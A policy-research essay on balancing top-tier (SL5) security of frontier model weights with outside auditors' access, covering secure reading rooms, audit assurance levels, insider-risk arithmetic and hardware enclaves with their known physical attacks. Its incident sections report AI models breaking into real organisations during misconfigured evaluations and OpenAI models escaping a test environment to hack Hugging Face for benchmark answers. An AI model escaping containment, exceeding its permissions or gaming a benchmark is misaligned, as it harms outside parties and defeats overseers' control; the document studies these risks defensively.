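Only some of these tools work at the scale of a frontier model, so the engineering view is partly a forecast that the rest will too. Its supporters are fairly open about this.

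A commenter on Nardo's post gave a reason to expect companies to do the engineering anyway. As the stakes rise, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own staff, so they will build interfaces that stay safe even if an adversary gains an employee's access. The commenter thought that a company with such interfaces could then admit outsiders numbering perhaps a fifth of its employees without much increase in risk. This seems to be the best argument for the view, because the insiders that SL5 has to guard against include the company's own researchers. The argument is weaker if the interfaces turn out to be secure only because they permit very few operations.

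Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, want to move the debate past the "current tension between openness and security". Their RUSI taskforce, supported by Google, held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier companies. They argue that because nobody has mapped the risks properly, developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators cannot do their work well. They propose a common list of seven risks, from model theft to access that persists after an evaluation ends, and a matrix that rates each risk for each type of access. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should carry them out.

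This approach appeals in practice because a company can refuse one risky kind of access without refusing them all. Hurel and colleagues grant that each step towards deeper access still brings more security risk along with more rigorous evaluation. They include exploitation by state-sponsored attackers among the dangers, but their framework covers evaluations in general and doesn't set out a design for SL5. Their aim is compatible with ruling out some of the deepest access, which may be necessary against a top-tier attacker.

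### Bringing researchers inside

If remote tools are not ready, a company can let a researcher work with the model on site. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed this on the Alignment Forum after the Mistral leak of January 2024. They argued that companies might respond to leaks by limiting auditors to an interface, but that queries alone are unreliable for finding hidden weaknesses and interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients. Giving auditors the weights would allow good audits but risk another leak.

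They propose the kind of secure reading room used in nuclear, aerospace and intelligence work, with much the same shielding and device ban as the Red Zones of the draft SL5 standard. Inside, the auditor has full access and can work as she likes. They also suggest a milder option: locked-down laptops that let the researcher view the screen and type but have no ports for copying files. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock a laptop remotely.

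One point in the proposal's favour is that a company following the draft would already be building such rooms for its employees. Letting auditors in adds people to the protected environment without necessarily adding a connection to the outside. But the draft bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so auditors would not have the freedom inside that the proposal describes. Volkov and colleagues also imagine secure rooms in universities, where academics could work on frontier models. If each room held its own copy of the weights, the company would have more sites to defend. If the rooms held only terminals, the company would need links that could withstand an attack by a state.

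Volkov and colleagues offer their proposal as an opinion piece, and they do not know whether working in such a room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. They hope to delay leaks, a more modest goal than SL5's, and accept that preventing them permanently may be impossible.

Miles Brundage made an institutional case for outside access in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), written with dozens of co-authors who do not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper calls for access deep enough to give auditors assurance, but secure enough to reassure companies. Auditors could work on company premises under controlled conditions or use monitored company devices. They could also adopt the "clean rooms" and "clean teams" of corporate mergers, in which selected people examine a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a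 conflict of interest. Different auditors could examine different parts of a company, so that none learns everything. The paper also supports using hardware enclaves, but notes that tests with Anthropic and UK AISI had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

The less the public is willing to take the company's word, the more access an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). Unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, these grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates assume early investment.

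| Level | Duration and cost | Access to the company's systems | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with its written reasoning and token scores | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, with samples of training and testing logs | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
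| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, data and hardware, with unannounced visits | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Possibly late 2027 |

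Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could provide most of what these levels require without giving outsiders free use of the weights. The conflict is harder to resolve at AAL-4, which is meant for people who suspect that the company itself may cheat. AAL-4 requires several independently chosen teams with full access to the organisation, while some of RAND's experts would allow only the low tens of people near the weights. Brundage and his co-authors anticipate part of this problem, saying that at AAL-4 governments would probably be involved and auditors might need security clearances.

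Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work in principle, because the developer keeps full control of the weights. In 2025 they considered it unfeasible as a general rule, because states may fear that foreign evaluators are spies, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has the standing to inspect nuclear material. They recommend voluntary visits in the meantime, and support remote evaluation partly as a substitute for on-site work.

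Under the strictest rules, bringing auditors inside the facility creates a new problem, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes as "handing off trust" to them. If almost nothing may leave the facility, people outside cannot check the auditors' reasoning and have to accept a short verdict. The auditors then need the trust of the public as well as that of the company's security staff.

### Where the views part

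These views rest on different expectations about a handful of questions, some of them technical and some about people.

- **How much risk does one more access channel add?** The security-first side treats every addition as a cost. The commenter on Nardo's post thought a modest number of outsiders need add little to the risk from employees.
- **Can hardware protect the weights from a top-tier attacker while outsiders run analyses on them?** The engineering view depends on this most, though companies also need sound hardware for researchers who work on site.
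- **Could permitted outputs carry the weights out?** RAND would let 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated SL5 network. The cap in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, about one megabyte per second, comes to some 2,600 gigabytes a month.
- **Is the research that remains still useful?** A researcher may get safe access to a model and find that the rules exclude the experiments she came to do.
- **Can outsiders pass the vetting and stay independent?** The company has to trust them with its secrets, and the public has to trust them to criticise the company.
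- **When would the conflict arise?** Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk given that May, set the SL5 Task Force the goal of making SL5 available to American AI companies within three years. Brundage and his co-authors thought the deepest audits might become feasible in 2027. Nardo wants outsiders to secure access within six to twelve months of July 2026, because early precedents may be hard to change.

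## How much risk one more access channel adds

An outside team gives an attacker more people to recruit, more accounts to steal and perhaps another network connection to attack. But an attacker can already choose among an AI company's employees, suppliers and customers. To decide whether to let the team in, the company needs to know how much its total exposure would rise, which depends a good deal on how exposed it already is.

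### What employees, suppliers and customers already expose

Employees have carried out some of the best-documented thefts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), he moved more than 1,000 files on Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account, using ordinary credentials and approved tools.

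OpenAI's staff also had wide access to its secrets. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company who said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted.

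These cases concern know-how and documents. If hundreds of engineers can already read a company's internal reports, showing them to one more careful evaluator adds little risk. But a company can restrict its weights to a few dozen people, and giving ten outsiders the same access would then add noticeable risk.

A company's suppliers also expose it to attack. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's systems as part of a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached salary information, meeting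 transcripts and Slack messages, but no source code or weights. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers had fixed the flaws. Anthropic was already exposed through many suppliers' systems, and an evaluator's laptop would have been one more.

The number of existing customers matters mainly when a researcher wants query access. Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* that Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview, its restricted model with strong hacking abilities. An evaluator who sends queries to the same model would add one more organisation, although she might also want a version without safeguards. The SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no customers, so the first outside evaluator would be the only source of the kind of exposure customers create. The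 same study could therefore add a good deal of risk for an internal model but almost none for a public one.

### What each kind of access makes possible

The Access-Risk Matrix from RUSI's taskforce is the most systematic attempt to compare kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** an attacker gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
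- **Capability reconstruction:** an attacker learns enough about the training process to build something similar.
- **Model manipulation:** an attacker alters the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour.
- **Jailbreaks:** an attacker gets around the safeguards and leaves the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's means of logging in.
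- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the evaluation is over.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives the ratings for three of the categories.

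| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and answers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Writing to internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

The three "medium" ratings for theft cover different attacks. Query access allows distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. Infrastructure access allows side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the hardware's behaviour. With write access to internals, a thief could remove the model's safety training and then take the weights. Writing gets a lower rating than reading because reading is enough to make a copy. A researcher who can change a model's internals can usually read them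 too, so the company should plan for both ratings.

Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous kind overall because it allows direct tampering. They rate queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall, although they rate queries as high risk for jailbreaks.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. They had little data, because companies disclose few incidents and some of the attacks in the matrix remain hypothetical. More importantly for a decision about access, a rating describes what an attacker could do with a channel, not how likely an attack is or how much the channel adds to what employees can already do. A "high" rating therefore doesn't show that giving ten outsiders access would greatly increase a company's risk.

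### Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts

An attacker who steals an evaluator's credentials can do anything the evaluator can do, and the activity appears in the logs under her name, so stolen credentials matter even if they only allow queries. A criminal can immediately use an account that gives access to a model without safeguards, and an attacker can use even an account with few permissions to explore the system and prepare a deeper intrusion.

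Accounts left open after a study ends make this worse. Nobody expects activity on them and perhaps nobody watches them, so a thief may have the months needed to imitate a model through queries. Hurel and colleagues think access to infrastructure is the hardest to detect and revoke, but they write that both problems amplify threats at every level of access. They nevertheless mark persistence as "not applicable" to reading internals, which is odd, since an account that can still read weights a month after the study is an obvious danger.

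A case from outside AI research illustrates credential theft. In August 2025 Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's chatbot. Businesses had connected the chatbot to their customer records, so the tokens let the attackers copy large volumes of those records. According to Salesloft, the attackers were looking for further credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts. An organisation that evaluates models for several developers would be in a similar position to Salesloft, because a single break-in could yield keys to all of those developers' systems.

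The defences are familiar from ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend expiring accounts, limited permissions, hardware security keys, and a check of the evaluator's own security before she gets access. Charnock and colleagues also proposed the first two. All four cost little compared with an SL5 facility.

They do require the company to know who has access to what, which can be hard with many users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Outlook Business, the company said it had about 90 minutes to comply and could not immediately identify the affected users, so it shut the models down for everyone. A research programme with ten named accounts would be far easier to switch off.

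### When trusted outsiders leaked a model

The leak of LLaMA's weights is the clearest case of research access leading to the loss of a model. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, because Meta had not intended to publish the weights but had protected them inadequately. Every recipient had a full copy, so any one of them could have leaked it. The leak is strong evidence against sending weights to researchers, but it provides little evidence about the risk from a researcher who works at a monitored terminal and never receives the file.

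The later Mythos case involved a supplier. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release (Reuters, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). One of them worked for a contractor (Fortune, 2026) and used that position to reach the model and then let others in, helped by information from an earlier data breach (Tom's Hardware). The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own core systems (The Next Web).

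In both cases someone with legitimate access, or someone close to them, let in people the company had not approved. The harm differed because LLaMA's recipients held the weights, and Meta could not get them back. The Mythos group could use the model only through Anthropic's systems, so the company could cut off their access.

None of these reports describes a professional evaluator who abused access to a closed model. That is mildly reassuring, but few evaluators have had deep access, and a company might not disclose such a case.

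### Evaluations that attacked real companies

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made outside testing look more dangerous for a different reason. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it was halting external cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) linked the pauses to unauthorised actions by the company's AI agents.

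In these incidents, the models attacked systems outside the test, but no outsider stole model weights from Anthropic. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks by people, unintentional failures and misbehaviour by the model, and their matrix deals mainly with the first two. The matrix is a poor guide to a misconfigured test in which a model attacks a real company, because that combines an unintentional failure with misbehaviour by the model.

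Tests can also go wrong in this way without outsiders. In the best-known incident of the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). The models were looking for answers to a benchmark. The danger comes from testing a capable hacking model in an environment that does not contain it. Outside evaluators increase this danger if they run their own test environments, because each is another one that someone can misconfigure.

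An SL5 facility would probably reduce this risk, because an air-gapped model can't attack anyone over the internet. The more immediate lesson for outside researchers is that companies may withdraw access after an incident even if nobody has tried to steal the weights.

### How the probabilities add up

A calculation with invented numbers helps show when an extra group of people matters. Suppose 50 employees can reach the weights, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised, whether by bribery, blackmail or a stolen credential. The chance that at least one is compromised during the year is then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 percent.

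Suppose the company now gives ten outsiders the same access. The middle column of the table applies if one compromised person is enough to steal the weights. The last column applies if the company enforces a two-person rule, so that a thief needs two compromised people in the same year.

| Who can reach the weights | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 employees at 0.1% each | 4.9% | 0.12% |
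| The same, plus 10 outsiders at 0.1% each | 5.8% | 0.17% |
| The same, plus 10 outsiders at 1% each | 14% | 0.98% |

Adding ten outsiders who are as hard to compromise as employees raises the total risk by about one percentage point, while adding ten who are ten times easier to compromise nearly triples it. So the number of outsiders matters less here than how well they are vetted and protected. Whether they can be vetted and protected as well as employees is a separate, difficult question.

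The two-person rule makes every arrangement much safer. Even with the weaker outsiders, the risk is a fifth of what employees alone posed without the rule. But adding these outsiders now raises the risk by a larger factor, about eightfold, partly because two compromised outsiders could approve each other's requests. Requiring one of the two people to be an employee lowers the risk from 0.98 to 0.57 percent. The draft SL5 standard is stricter and requires one of the two to be a custodian with the highest clearance.

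A company can also give outsiders access with no path to the weights. If the barrier is perfect, compromising an outsider doesn't help the attacker, and the risk stays at the employees' 4.9 percent. Perfect barriers are unlikely, partly because permitted results might carry information about the weights. If one compromise in 20 lets the attacker through, ten of the weaker outsiders raise the total to 5.4 percent, even without a two-person rule. They add about half as much risk as ten well-vetted outsiders with employees' access, so a good barrier can reduce risk more than excellent vetting.

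These sums assume that compromises are independent, but often they are not, and this could change the results a lot. If all ten outsiders work for one organisation, a break-in there may expose all their accounts together. For a given risk per person, this lowers the chance that at least one is compromised, because the compromises overlap. It also weakens a two-person rule that lets two colleagues approve each other.

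The other omission is more serious at SL5. A top-tier attacker looks for the weakest person and can spend years on the attempt, so a fixed yearly chance for each person is unrealistic. If such an attacker had a 5 percent chance of succeeding against each of the 50 employees, the chance of succeeding against at least one would be 92 percent. Adding ten outsiders with the same weakness would raise it only to 95 percent. The outsiders would add little because the risk from employees was already so high.

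If the company instead improved its defences until each employee's chance was 0.01 percent, the total would be 0.5 percent. Ten outsiders at 1 percent each would then raise it to 10 percent, a twentyfold increase. It is reasonable to say that an evaluator adds little risk under today's poor security, when a state could already steal the weights, but this argument weakens as a company approaches SL5. At that level, outsiders need to be about as well protected as employees, or the barrier between them and the weights needs to be very good.

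### The flaws that outsiders find

Outside testers can also make a company safer. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron found a way from OpenAI's public discussion forum into its employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into its main code repository. They stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data and told OpenAI what they had found, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI and the forum's supplier then fixed the flaws, which a foreign intelligence service could have exploited in secret. People familiar with the repository told Mint that it held valuable algorithmic secrets but probably no weights.

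In the invented example, ten well-vetted outsiders offset the risk they add if their discoveries reduce everyone's chance of compromise by about a sixth. That seems possible for a good team at a company with ordinary defences. The ten weaker outsiders would have to reduce it by about two thirds, which would be much harder.

However, the people who find such flaws are mostly different from those who want to study models. RUSI's commentary distinguishes evaluators, who test a model's safety and security, from cybersecurity researchers, who use models to find and fix weaknesses elsewhere. An interpretability researcher who spends a month studying a model's activations is unlikely to notice a flaw in the company's discussion forum. Hacktron and Cathedral found their flaws without any research access to a model's internals.

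Inviting people to attack a company's systems has its own risks. Anthropic said it had detected some of Cathedral's activity through monitoring before the startup reported it, and had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

A company can get most of the benefit by paying outsiders to attack its systems without giving them the weights, which is close to what RAND advised. The argument that outside access helps uncover flaws therefore supports outside security testing more than white-box research. The main exception is the research environment itself. To check whether a user with a researcher's permissions can reach the weights from there, the company has to give at least a few outside testers the same permissions.

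## Whether a research enclave's hardware can withstand a top-tier state

Hardware enclaves are the main technical reason to think that outsiders could study a model's internals without being able to steal the model. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the Gemini test, claims in an announcement for a November 2026 event that confidential computing (computing inside such enclaves) "dissolves the trade-off" between scrutiny and security. That is plausible if the enclave only has to stop a curious evaluator or a cloud company's administrator, but a top-tier state can also recruit the people who maintain the machines, tamper with chips on their way to the data centre, or steal the manufacturer's keys. Against a state, today's enclaves are useful only as one layer of protection inside a guarded building with no internet connection, which rules out most of the remote access their supporters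 hope for.

### How the most developed design works

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes "de facto glass-box" evaluation. Like the earlier plan by Tlaie and Farrell, this approach would let evaluators examine a model's internal computations without seeing its raw parameters. It combines enclave hardware, a standard interface for the signals evaluators may request, and a controlled channel for exporting their results.

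Alejandro Tlaie developed the approach at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, which has also described it in a whitepaper. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, explain how an evaluation would run. They write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave product Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The process has four steps:

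1. The developer supplies the weights and the software that runs the model. The evaluator supplies the test data and the code for the test. Both agree on the computation in advance.
2. The enclave starts and produces an attestation. The developer checks that only the agreed code will handle the weights, and the evaluator checks that her test will run as agreed.
3. The test runs inside the enclave, and the interface gives the evaluator's code access to selected signals from the model.
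4. Exit controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves. The evaluator receives the results, while the weights stay in the enclave.

The interface gives the evaluator four kinds of signal. She can record activations, and she can change them to see how the model's behaviour changes, which is called steering. She can compute input gradients, which measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the answer. Many large models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In these models, she can also see which experts were used. These signals would support much AL3 work, but not retraining the model towards goals she chooses.

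Attestation can show that the enclave loaded a file with a particular fingerprint, but not that the company serves the same file to its customers or uses it for its own research. McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that auditors will know they are testing the correct weights therefore holds only if auditors also have evidence from outside the enclave about which weights are correct.

The ICML paper describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the interface is a concrete design that has yet to be built and tested. The paper presents a formal threat model and argues that its exit controls limit how much an evaluator could extract. It says developers refuse deep access because they fear exposing trade secrets. Easing that fear requires much weaker security than stopping an OC5 operation, because a typical evaluator will not open the server or bribe a technician.

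The paper offers three ways to deploy the system. They differ in whom each party has to trust, so a developer who rejects one might accept another. In any deployment, who physically controls the machine matters most for protection against a state.

### What teams have run so far

According to OpenMined, people had assumed that a giant model would run very slowly in an enclave, but nobody had published measurements. Pour Demain then ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 processors, and recorded the model's internals with vllm-lens, an interpretability library from UK AISI. The team could use existing software partly because modern enclaves can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that developers therefore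 no longer have to write custom software for enclaves.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report how much the protection slowed the work. The times in the table come from a second model, with the same measurements taken under each setup.

| Setup | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary operation | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Operations sent to the processor one at a time | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
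| The same, with the interpretability tool recording | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

For GLM-5.1 itself, the extra time was 6.7 percent in ordinary operation and 33.4 percent with the tool. Normally the graphics processor (GPU) running the model records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them on a single instruction from the main processor (CPU). The tool has to copy activations between layers, so it turns the recording off, and the CPU then sends each operation separately over an encrypted link. Encryption adds a small delay to each transmission, which accounts for the difference.

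Most of the slowdown comes from recording activations, which made the job 3.5 times slower than ordinary operation with protection off and 4.9 times slower with it on. Interpretability researchers already accept most of this slowdown on unprotected machines. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid part of it by switching off the recording only for the layers under study. Speed is therefore a weak objection to research enclaves, at least for a model that fits on one server.

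The GLM-5.1 test had no secret weights to protect, because anyone can download that model. The Gemini test by Trask and colleagues had secret weights, but its evaluators could only send prompts. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a forerunner to the Gemini test, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ran in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. That test involved neither deep access nor secrets, since it tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public dataset.

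In the Gemini test, Google and the evaluators each submitted code, and the enclave ran it only after both had approved it. The system lets either side hide parts of its code if an automatic checker confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. But Gemini depended on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect or check all the code. One of the evaluators, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew this and accepted it. The evaluators also relied on Google's own service to verify the attestation.

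These compromises mainly weakened the evaluators' protection against Google. Google DeepMind (2026) also presented the test mainly as a way to keep exam questions from ending up in training data. The test provides little evidence about whether an enclave can protect weights from a hostile host, because Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran in. It also used only one GPU, whereas Trask and colleagues expect frontier models, which are growing beyond trillions of parameters, to need clusters of protected machines with encrypted connections. They list this as future work.

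### What SL5 asks of the chips

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators in a Weight Enclave to protect a model even if an attacker controls the host computer, intercepts data between chips or physically attacks the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerators would decrypt it. They would encrypt all data again before sending it to the host. Each accelerator would have its own identity and keys, and would run only authorised code.

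Commercial chips do not yet meet these requirements. As of March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depended on an enclave in the CPU to isolate their memory and verify their code, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker who finds a flaw in the CPU's enclave may therefore also get past the GPU's protections. The developer has to trust two complicated products, often from different manufacturers, whereas SL5 calls for an accelerator that can protect itself.

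Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a model while hiding its weights, its users' data or both, and it considers both accelerators with built-in support for this and ones that rely on a CPU enclave. It shows that a company has to secure not only the chips but also the procedure for delivering the model to the enclave and the environment in which engineers build the enclave's software. If an attacker slips malicious code into that build environment and no reviewer notices, the enclave will produce a genuine attestation for that code.

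Support for enclaves also varies between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the chip designers that have built or announced some version of confidential computing. But after an October 2025 workshop, elsiejang1 reported in a newsletter article, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, that Google's own AI accelerators did not yet support it. The article also said that frontier companies were spreading their work across more kinds of hardware. If a company's best model runs on a chip without this support, the company would have to adapt the model to another chip before outsiders could study it in an enclave. The outsiders would then need some assurance that the adapted version behaves like the original.

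The composition attacks that worry Thiergart and colleagues are a particular problem for a research enclave, because an outsider writes some of the code. The approved list in the Gemini test ensures that no hidden function opens a network connection. But the evaluator receives a result, and a sequence of permitted calculations could write fragments of the weights into numbers that look like test scores. Attestation doesn't help, because the enclave is running exactly the code that both sides approved. How much an attacker could steal this way depends on the size of the permitted outputs.

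Enclave users also have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that users can have very high confidence in an enclave if they think the manufacturer and the cloud provider are unlikely to collude. That assumption is sensible because both companies have reputations to protect, but a top-tier state does not need their consent if it can steal the manufacturer's certification keys and place an agent in the data centre. It is hard to rule out an OC5 operation doing both.

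France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. It can hinder attacks by the machine's operator and by other customers on the same hardware. ANSSI adds that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own.

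### Attackers who can touch the machine

The threat models for commercial enclaves exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, so manufacturers don't promise protection if someone opens the server. Academic researchers published three physical attacks in autumn 2025. Battering RAM, from a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 worth of equipment to defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD enclaves. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an Intel enclave's attestation key for less than $1,000. An overlapping team then presented TEE.fail, which also cost less than $1,000 and obtained attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. That team showed that the attack could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU.

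All three attacks require physical access to a machine, so their low price doesn't mean that anyone can carry them out in a real data centre. The cost of equipment wouldn't stop a state with a billion dollars in any case. The results matter because they show how little protection remains once an attacker has access.

Stealing attestation keys is worse than breaking into a single machine. An attacker who has the keys could make an unprotected computer pass for a genuine enclave, and a developer that relied only on the attestation would send its weights there. The keys could come from a chip the attacker bought legally and took apart in their own lab. So guarding the research machine is not enough if the developer accepts a valid signature from any chip of the right type.

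*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that enclaves need research into tamper-proofing before they can resist people with unsupervised physical access. Whether an attacker could get such access to a research enclave depends on the security of the building that houses it.

### Putting the enclave in a guarded building

A defender of enclaves can reply that the chip would not have to resist a state alone, because an SL5 facility would already surround the server with guards, shielding, an air gap and regular inspections. A spy would need an insider to attack the hardware, and the insider would need the right equipment, enough time near the machine and a way to avoid leaving any trace that an inspector might find.

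This seems right to me as far as it goes.

With a hardware enclave, a corrupt administrator would have to tamper with a device that her colleagues inspect, whereas she could otherwise copy the weights with a few ordinary commands. The developer also knows which chips it bought and can reject an attestation from any other chip, so keys stolen from a chip elsewhere would be of little use.

A physical attack does not always need an insider, because a supplier or courier could alter a server before it reaches the building. Thiergart and colleagues try to prevent this with tests for counterfeits, physical inspection and tamper detection, but a company must still find a modification that a state has carefully hidden. Large clusters also need frequent repairs, and each repair gives a technician a reason to open a machine. The defence therefore depends heavily on suppliers and staff vetting.

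This defence also rules out most kinds of remote access. It works only if the machine is in the guarded building, so with present hardware a research enclave at an evaluator's office or in an ordinary public cloud would fall short of SL5. It also assumes an air gap, so the evaluator can't log in over the internet. An internet connection would let a state search for flaws in the enclave's software from abroad, for years, without recruiting anyone. In the Gemini test, Google streamed the weights over encrypted connections into a cloud machine. That may be a reasonable risk for a small model already on sale, but it would break the draft standard's rules for a model that needs SL5 protection.

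An evaluator who cannot travel could send her prompts and code to the company, whose staff would screen them, carry them across the air gap and bring back the approved results. Attestation would be valuable here, because she would no longer have to rely entirely on the staff's account of how they ran her test. Alternatively, she could use a terminal in another secured facility if the encrypted link between the buildings could withstand an attack by a state, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that it could.

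However, the guards work for the company, so they keep spies away from the hardware but do not stop the company from tampering with it to read the evaluator's secret questions or fake an attestation. An evaluator who suspects the company of cheating would want seals on the machine, joint inspections or an independent host. Each of these brings more outsiders close to the weights, which may make the company less confident in its security.

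### Better hardware

Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research architecture for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The accelerator isolates its own memory, so the developer no longer has to trust the CPU. Its firmware also attests to the order in which tasks run, which could help against composition attacks. An American company would need its own chip supplier to adopt the idea years in advance. The alternative, verified fused kernels, requires no help from the chipmaker but complicates the company's own software.

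The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes an addition to AI accelerators that would withstand physical tampering, even by states. Its main purpose is to let countries verify agreements about AI without seeing each other's secrets. The design would be fully open source so that every party could examine it and rely less on the manufacturer's word. In 2024 there was no finished chip to test.

RAND's tamper-proof device, which would run a model but never release its weights, goes further, but it is still only a proposal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible security projects. Confidential computing for AI systems came fourth in importance, and designing and building a "tamper-proof secure weight module" came eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects.

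Such a module would probably protect the weights better than a general-purpose enclave because it would have fewer functions, but this would also limit outside researchers to the uses its designers had planned for. If it offered inference and limited fine-tuning, it would support query access and part of AL2. To support deeper work, designers would have to build the signals from the ICML paper's interface into the module and show that no combination of them reveals the weights. Adding another signal later might require new hardware.

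*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to avoid any digital component that both sides have to trust. The parties would repeat computations and compare the results, while physical monitoring guards against tampering. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the repetition if they become practical for such work. In a research enclave, this design could let an evaluator check the company's results without relying on a chipmaker's keys, but it would use more computing power and someone would still have to watch the machines.

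Physical security may improve slowly because few customers need a chip that can withstand attacks in a state's laboratory. The largest buyers of confidential computing, such as banks that rent protected servers, mainly want to keep their data from the cloud company's administrators and other customers, and existing enclaves already help with that. AI companies and governments that want such a chip by 2028 or 2029 will probably have to ask for it and pay for much of the work themselves.

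## Whether permitted outputs could carry the weights out

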